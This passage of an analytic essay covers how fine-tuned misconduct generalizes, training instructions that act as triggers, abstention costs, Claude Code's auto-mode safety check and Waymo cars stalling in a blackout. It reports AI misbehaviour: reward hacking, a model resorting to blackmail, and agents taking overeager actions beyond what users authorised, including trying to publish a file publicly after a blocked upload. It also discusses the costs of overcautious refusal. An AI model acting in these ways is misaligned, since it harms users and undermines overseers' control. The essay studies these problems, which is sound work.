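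*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that this method reduced the spread of misconduct by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiments. The paper replaces the instruction with a temporary addition to the model's parameters. The basic version strongly suppresses the unwanted trait, but the model also retains less of the trait developers wanted.

The training instruction can become a trigger for bad behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well without an instruction, but it gave some bad answers under harmless ones such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". They also trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong trivia answers under an instruction that asked for them. When another model had written the wrong answers used in training, repeating the instruction later produced bad answers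 to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and instructions that were only similar had no effect.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured the spread more directly. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice in one field, such as medicine, then counted unsafe answers in that field and in others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. If p is the rate in the training field and q the rate in another field, the results roughly followed

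Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and about 84% becomes 1. The slope β determines how quickly misconduct in the other field grows as the model learns misconduct in the first field, and α sets the starting level. For each pair of fields, models of different sizes and from different developers lay close to the same line. When one model was left out, a line fitted to the others still gave useful predictions for it, though these were less reliable for unsafe advice than for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily).

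Common ways of restraining training hardly changed the slope. They include penalising large parameters, training for less time and using LoRA, which limits how complicated the changes to the model can be. These methods reduced the spread of misconduct mainly by making the model learn less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also varied the training schedule, but found no run in which the misconduct was clearly narrower and the model learned the examples equally well.

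Training only part of the model worked better. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three at a time. The slope for unsafe medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. If α is −1 in both cases and the model gives unsafe medical advice 90% of the time, the formula predicts unsafe do-it-yourself advice 42% of the time with the steeper slope and 30% with the shallower one.

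Training the last layers gave a shallower slope for all ten pairs of fields tested with unsafe advice. Sycophancy, however, spread almost completely to new fields whichever layers were trained. A method that narrows one trait may therefore not narrow another, and this experiment did not test narrowing a model's idea of what is acceptable.

Training a model in good traits may also keep the effects of later bad training from spreading. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, one of which they had earlier trained in good traits. Both became much worse at health questions, but on a general test of misconduct, the score of the model with the earlier training fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the other. The model without that training had not had any reinforcement learning, so the researchers can't tell whether the good traits made the difference or whether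 any long course of reinforcement learning would have had the same effect.

### What this means for the three proposals

These results support letting the learner decide how to extend a label. A small amount of training in one field improved behavior in many others, without anyone having to define a boundary. The intended rule also seems to be among those a model can easily learn, which suits Armstrong and Gorman's approach. But the villain's rule is among them too, and the experiments with triggers show that a single model can follow one rule on a road trip and another on a fishing trip.

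Average results are weak evidence about rare disasters. Dubiński and colleagues asked each of eight standard questions 100 times. If a model gives no bad answers in 800 attempts, we can be 95% confident that its average rate of bad answers on those questions is below about 0.4%. That limit doesn't apply once a user mentions fishing, and this exception matters most where a single mistake could be disastrous.

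This favours the kind of cautious default Yudkowsky wants, but these models don't have one. Claude 4 had in effect learned to behave well only in chats, and outside them it did whatever pretraining made likely, which sometimes meant blackmail. To give a language model a conservative boundary, developers would have to train it to refuse cases outside that boundary, and the refusal would also have to extend to cases unlike its training examples.

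Asking a person helps only if the model recognises that it should ask. Nothing about a bored user on a fishing trip suggests that the question needs checking. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that recent models were relatively weak at staying open to correction and at being transparent about their reasoning and knowledge. A model needs both abilities to decide when to consult someone.

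## What it costs to refuse the unprecedented

An AI that recognised and refused every unfamiliar case would avoid many disasters but might get very little done. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Taylor warned that a system held to her own limit on unnatural burritos "could very well end up paralyzed". Refusals would be common because, when 20 features matter, almost every good burrito is unfamiliar in some respect.

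Taylor's theorem limits only the harm a system does, so it doesn't help here. A commenter on her post noted that if benefits count too, nothing limits how much worse a quantiliser can do than someone acting at random.

When an AI refuses a good plan, people lose whatever the plan would have achieved. If the AI asks before it refuses, somebody has to answer. If it stops partway through a job, the unfinished work may do damage. And if it refuses or asks too often, its users may switch to a less careful system.

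### Choosing between accepting, refusing and asking

Let p be the probability that a plan is acceptable, C the cost of carrying out a bad plan, w the cost of refusing a good one, and q the cost of asking a person. If the person always answers correctly, the expected costs are

accepting: (1 − p)C

refusing: pw

asking: q

and the AI should choose whichever is lowest. This is a version of Chow's rule, a standard result in pattern recognition about when a classifier should abstain.

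Suppose C is 1,000, w is 1 and q is 0.1. The AI should then accept a plan if p is above 0.9999, refuse it if p is below 0.1, and ask about everything in between. If nobody is available to answer, it should accept a plan only if p is above about 0.999. In the table, w and q stay the same and C, the cost of a bad plan, varies.

| Cost of a bad plan (C) | Accept without asking above | Accept above, if nobody can answer |
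|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.9999 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999999 | 0.999999 |

The difficulty is estimating p. For familiar plans, designers can estimate it by counting past outcomes. If 30,000 plans of the same sort all turned out well, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 such plans are bad. A plan without precedent has no such record, so the AI has to rely on its own judgement of how far the label extends. If it puts p at 0.99995 when the true value is 0.99, it will accept a plan with an expected loss of 10, a hundred times the loss from asking a question.

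So the rule needs an accurate estimate of p for novel cases, where estimates are least reliable. A conservative boundary avoids estimating p by treating it as low whenever a plan has no close precedent. This protects people from an overconfident AI, but they lose w each time the AI refuses an unprecedented plan that was fine.

### What it costs to miss fewer dangerous actions

Anthropic has published figures from Claude Code that show how quickly wrongful refusals can grow as a system becomes more cautious. Claude Code lets Claude write software and run commands on a developer's computer. It normally asks the developer's permission for risky steps, but in "auto mode" an automated check decides instead.

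According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check has two stages. A quick filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, evaluates each action that reaches it. A slower stage then reasons about the flagged actions and allows those that seem safe.

| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
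| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is a dangerous step that Claude takes to help with a task but that goes beyond what the user authorised. The quick filter alone misses fewer than half as many of these as both stages together, but it blocks about 21 times as many harmless actions. In a session with 200 harmless actions, the filter alone would block about 17 of them, and both stages would block about one. If a person had to review every blocked action, 91.5% of harmless actions would go ahead without review under the filter alone, compared with 99.6% under both stages.

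The figures for harmless actions come from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, who may not work like other users. Anthropic tested only 52 real overeager actions, so the true rate, measured at 17%, could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

Anthropic has kept the harm from a wrongful block (w in the decision rule) fairly small by letting the task continue. Claude gets the reason for the refusal and can look for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

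But an AI that looks for another way may settle on the nearest unblocked strategy, so Anthropic also instructs Claude not to work around a block. The alternatives Claude finds aren't always safer. Once, when a report failed to upload to an internal drive at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode stopped the attempt.

### When every car asks at once

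Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each question, which is reasonable if questions arrive independently. They didn't on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis, and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a major power failure, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and added to congestion. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) says the taxis froze and caused traffic jams.

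Waymo (2026) later gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. Some signals failed as early as noon without causing the cars notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise far above normal, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during which they could not proceed without help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The total overstates the effect of the requests because it includes stops caused by traffic and other drivers.

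*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked the street at the substation where the outage began, and firefighters had to move it so more units could get in.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo apologised at a later hearing and said the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline.

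Waymo and the city both have an interest in how regulators see the event. Waymo opposes new rules in response to it, while the city wants the state to require emergency plans. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes a Waymo representative saying that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". The city's fire department records list three, which is consistent with his statement, though the city says its staff were too busy to record everything. The city also concedes that it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

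Such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and usually receive 10. If a power cut raises that to 30, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After 55 minutes, 550 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait about 27 minutes. The theoretical limits on how many questions a learner needs can't predict this backlog, because they don't account for when the questions arrive.

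Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That seems right, since each car was following Waymo's instructions. The confirmation checks dated from early in the service and had worked in smaller outages. But an event that makes one junction unfamiliar will often do the same to hundreds of others, so designers should expect many cars to request help at once.

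Refusing also became more harmful, because a stationary car was now blocking streets that ambulances needed. Stopping in a junction does this extra harm whether or not it would have been safe to cross, so if we call it s, the expected harm of refusing becomes pw + s. With C at 1,000, w at 1 and nobody available to answer, the AI should carry on if p is above 0.994 when s is 5, and above about 0.5 when s is 500.

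### When people stop reading the questions

Chow's rule also assumes that the person gives the right answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. The company's earlier figure was 93%. Most of the commands are safe, so a high approval rate isn't a fault in itself. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment to find out how many dangerous commands people would catch.

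In one experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught only six that it missed, so a system that stopped every command flagged by either auto mode or a tester would have caught 943.

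If a person catches a share d of bad plans and approves all the good ones, the expected cost of asking is

q + (1 − p)(1 − d)C

With d at 0.136 and the other values unchanged, asking is best only if p is between about 0.9990 and 0.9993. Below that range the AI should refuse, and above it the AI should go ahead. A perfect checker would be worth consulting for any p between 0.1 and 0.9999, so most of the value of asking disappears when the person has stopped paying attention.

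Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, and developers may be more careful with their own. Anthropic's figures from real use also favor auto mode, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

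Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, so they do seem to read some questions. Many of those rejections may concern taste or cost, not safety, but they suggest that people pay more attention to one question about a plan than to fifty about its steps. That favours Yudkowsky's idea of flagging the unusual steps in a plan before it starts, as long as there are few enough of them.

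Users who tire of questions can also switch them off. As of June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let Claude run some shell commands without asking. Nearly all of these rules allowed any command or were broad enough to have the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Suppose a system that asks for permission does serious harm in 1 session in 10,000, and one that never asks does so in 10. If users turn off the checks in a quarter of sessions, the overall rate is 3.25 in 10,000. A less strict system that did harm in 2 sessions in 10,000 would be safer if nobody switched it off. These rates are invented, and some developers turn off the checks only where a mistake can do little damage. Still, making a system stricter may increase harm if the designer ignores how users react.

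### What Anthropic tells Claude to do

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and conduct the company wants from its models. Anthropic rejects the idea that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe, and considers the risk of Claude being too cautious as real as the risk of it being harmful. The overcautious behaviours it wants Claude to avoid include refusing a reasonable request because of a very unlikely harm, misjudging a request by its superficial features, and checking in more often than a simple task requires.

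Claude is supposed to weigh the harm of answering against the harm of refusing, much as in Chow's rule. One exercise is to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best policy for all of them. Anthropic thinks some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer. If we ignore the option of asking a clarifying question, that makes sense only if one misuse does at least about a million times as much harm as refusing one honest user.

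The guidance is more conservative about steps that Claude might take on its own initiative. Anthropic gives the example of Claude discovering mid-task that the company using it is running a huge financial fraud. Reporting the fraud could be a mistake even if it seems obviously right, because Claude may not know the whole situation, may be unable to verify the evidence, and may be the target of a deception meant to provoke it into acting. Anthropic therefore asks for "a strong prior towards conventional, expected behavior". If Claude thinks it should depart from what people want, it should raise concerns or decline to continue rather than do anything more drastic.

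An AI should preferably refuse a task before starting it. Anthropic compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation in advance instead of stopping halfway through. This is good advice when the problem is visible beforehand, but it doesn't help when a self-driving car's lights fail after it has set off. Anthropic also thinks it is rarely harmful for Claude to pause when the company asks it to. That is probably true of a system that writes text and code, but less so of one that drives cars.

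This guidance resembles conservative planning, but it doesn't draw a learned narrow boundary. Its preference for convention applies when Claude would depart from what people expect of it, and helping with an unfamiliar request may not be such a departure. Claude should generally help with a request that the business deploying it didn't mention, as long as the request fits the spirit of the business's instructions. A conservative concept would exclude that request until someone had approved a similar one.

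Anthropic gives Claude seven absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints, including one against helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. They apply only when Claude knows that an action is prohibited or thinks it quite likely. Claude uses its general judgement in uncertain cases. Refusing always complies with the hard constraints, but Anthropic warns that it may conflict with its other aims for Claude.

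Anthropic relies on training to make Claude apply the written guidance to cases the guidance doesn't mention, rather than on a measure of how closely a case resembles approved examples. Claude may therefore extend the guidance incorrectly, as can happen with any learned rule.

### Keeping the boundary narrow only for serious risks

A defender of conservatism could answer that the boundary can be narrower where mistakes do more harm. The AI could use its own judgement where mistakes do little harm, keep to precedent where they could be disastrous, and gain more freedom as people approve new cases. Chow's rule supports varying the boundary with the harm at stake. If a bad plan would do 1 unit of harm, the AI can accept the plan when it is 90% confident that it is good, but if a bad plan would do a million units, the AI needs to be 99.99999% confident.

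Claude Code's auto mode already uses something close to a conservative boundary. Claude can read files and edit those in the current project without a check, since reading changes nothing and developers can review and undo the edits. An automated check covers riskier actions and treats anything Claude chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, so a fairly narrow default can be practical, at least in software.

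Designers of a coding tool can list many nearly harmless actions, but nobody has such a list for nanomachines, so the AI would have to judge the stakes of an unprecedented action as well as its acceptability. If it estimates the loss from a bad plan at 10 when the true loss is 1,000, it will accept any plan with p above 0.99. A plan with p at 0.995 then has an expected loss of 5, compared with 0.1 for asking a question. This approach also wouldn't have helped much in San Francisco, where crossing a dark junction could cause a crash and waiting could delay an ambulance.

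The suggestion that approvals should widen the boundary came soon after the burrito problem itself. Taylor's post considers raising the permitted level of unnaturalness as people approve more burritos. Waymo did something similar after the power cut. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said the company can now tell its cars about a regional outage, so that they "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026).

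The 7,000 crossings are a large set of precedents. If they were independent and all went safely, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 2,300 such crossings is dangerous. But they happened in one city on one day, and remote workers had approved some of them. They are also weak evidence about crossings after an earthquake, which could put out the same lights and also damage the roads. A permission based on the lights alone would still apply after an earthquake.

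Approvals are weaker evidence than safe outcomes. Suppose 1% of the plans an AI proposes are bad, and its user is as inattentive as the average tester in Anthropic's study. After the user approves a plan, the chance that it is bad falls only from 1% to about 0.87%, or to about 0.95% late in a long session. An AI that widened its boundary after every approval would gain much more freedom than this evidence justifies.

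Both of Anthropic's reports contain signs of this. In most of the overeager actions that auto mode missed and Anthropic examined, the automated check had detected the danger but had interpreted some earlier consent too broadly. Anthropic says it hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Developers make the same mistake when they respond to a run of harmless requests by approving every command of that type. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these permissions, so it is safer partly because it doesn't apply some of the precedents its users have set.
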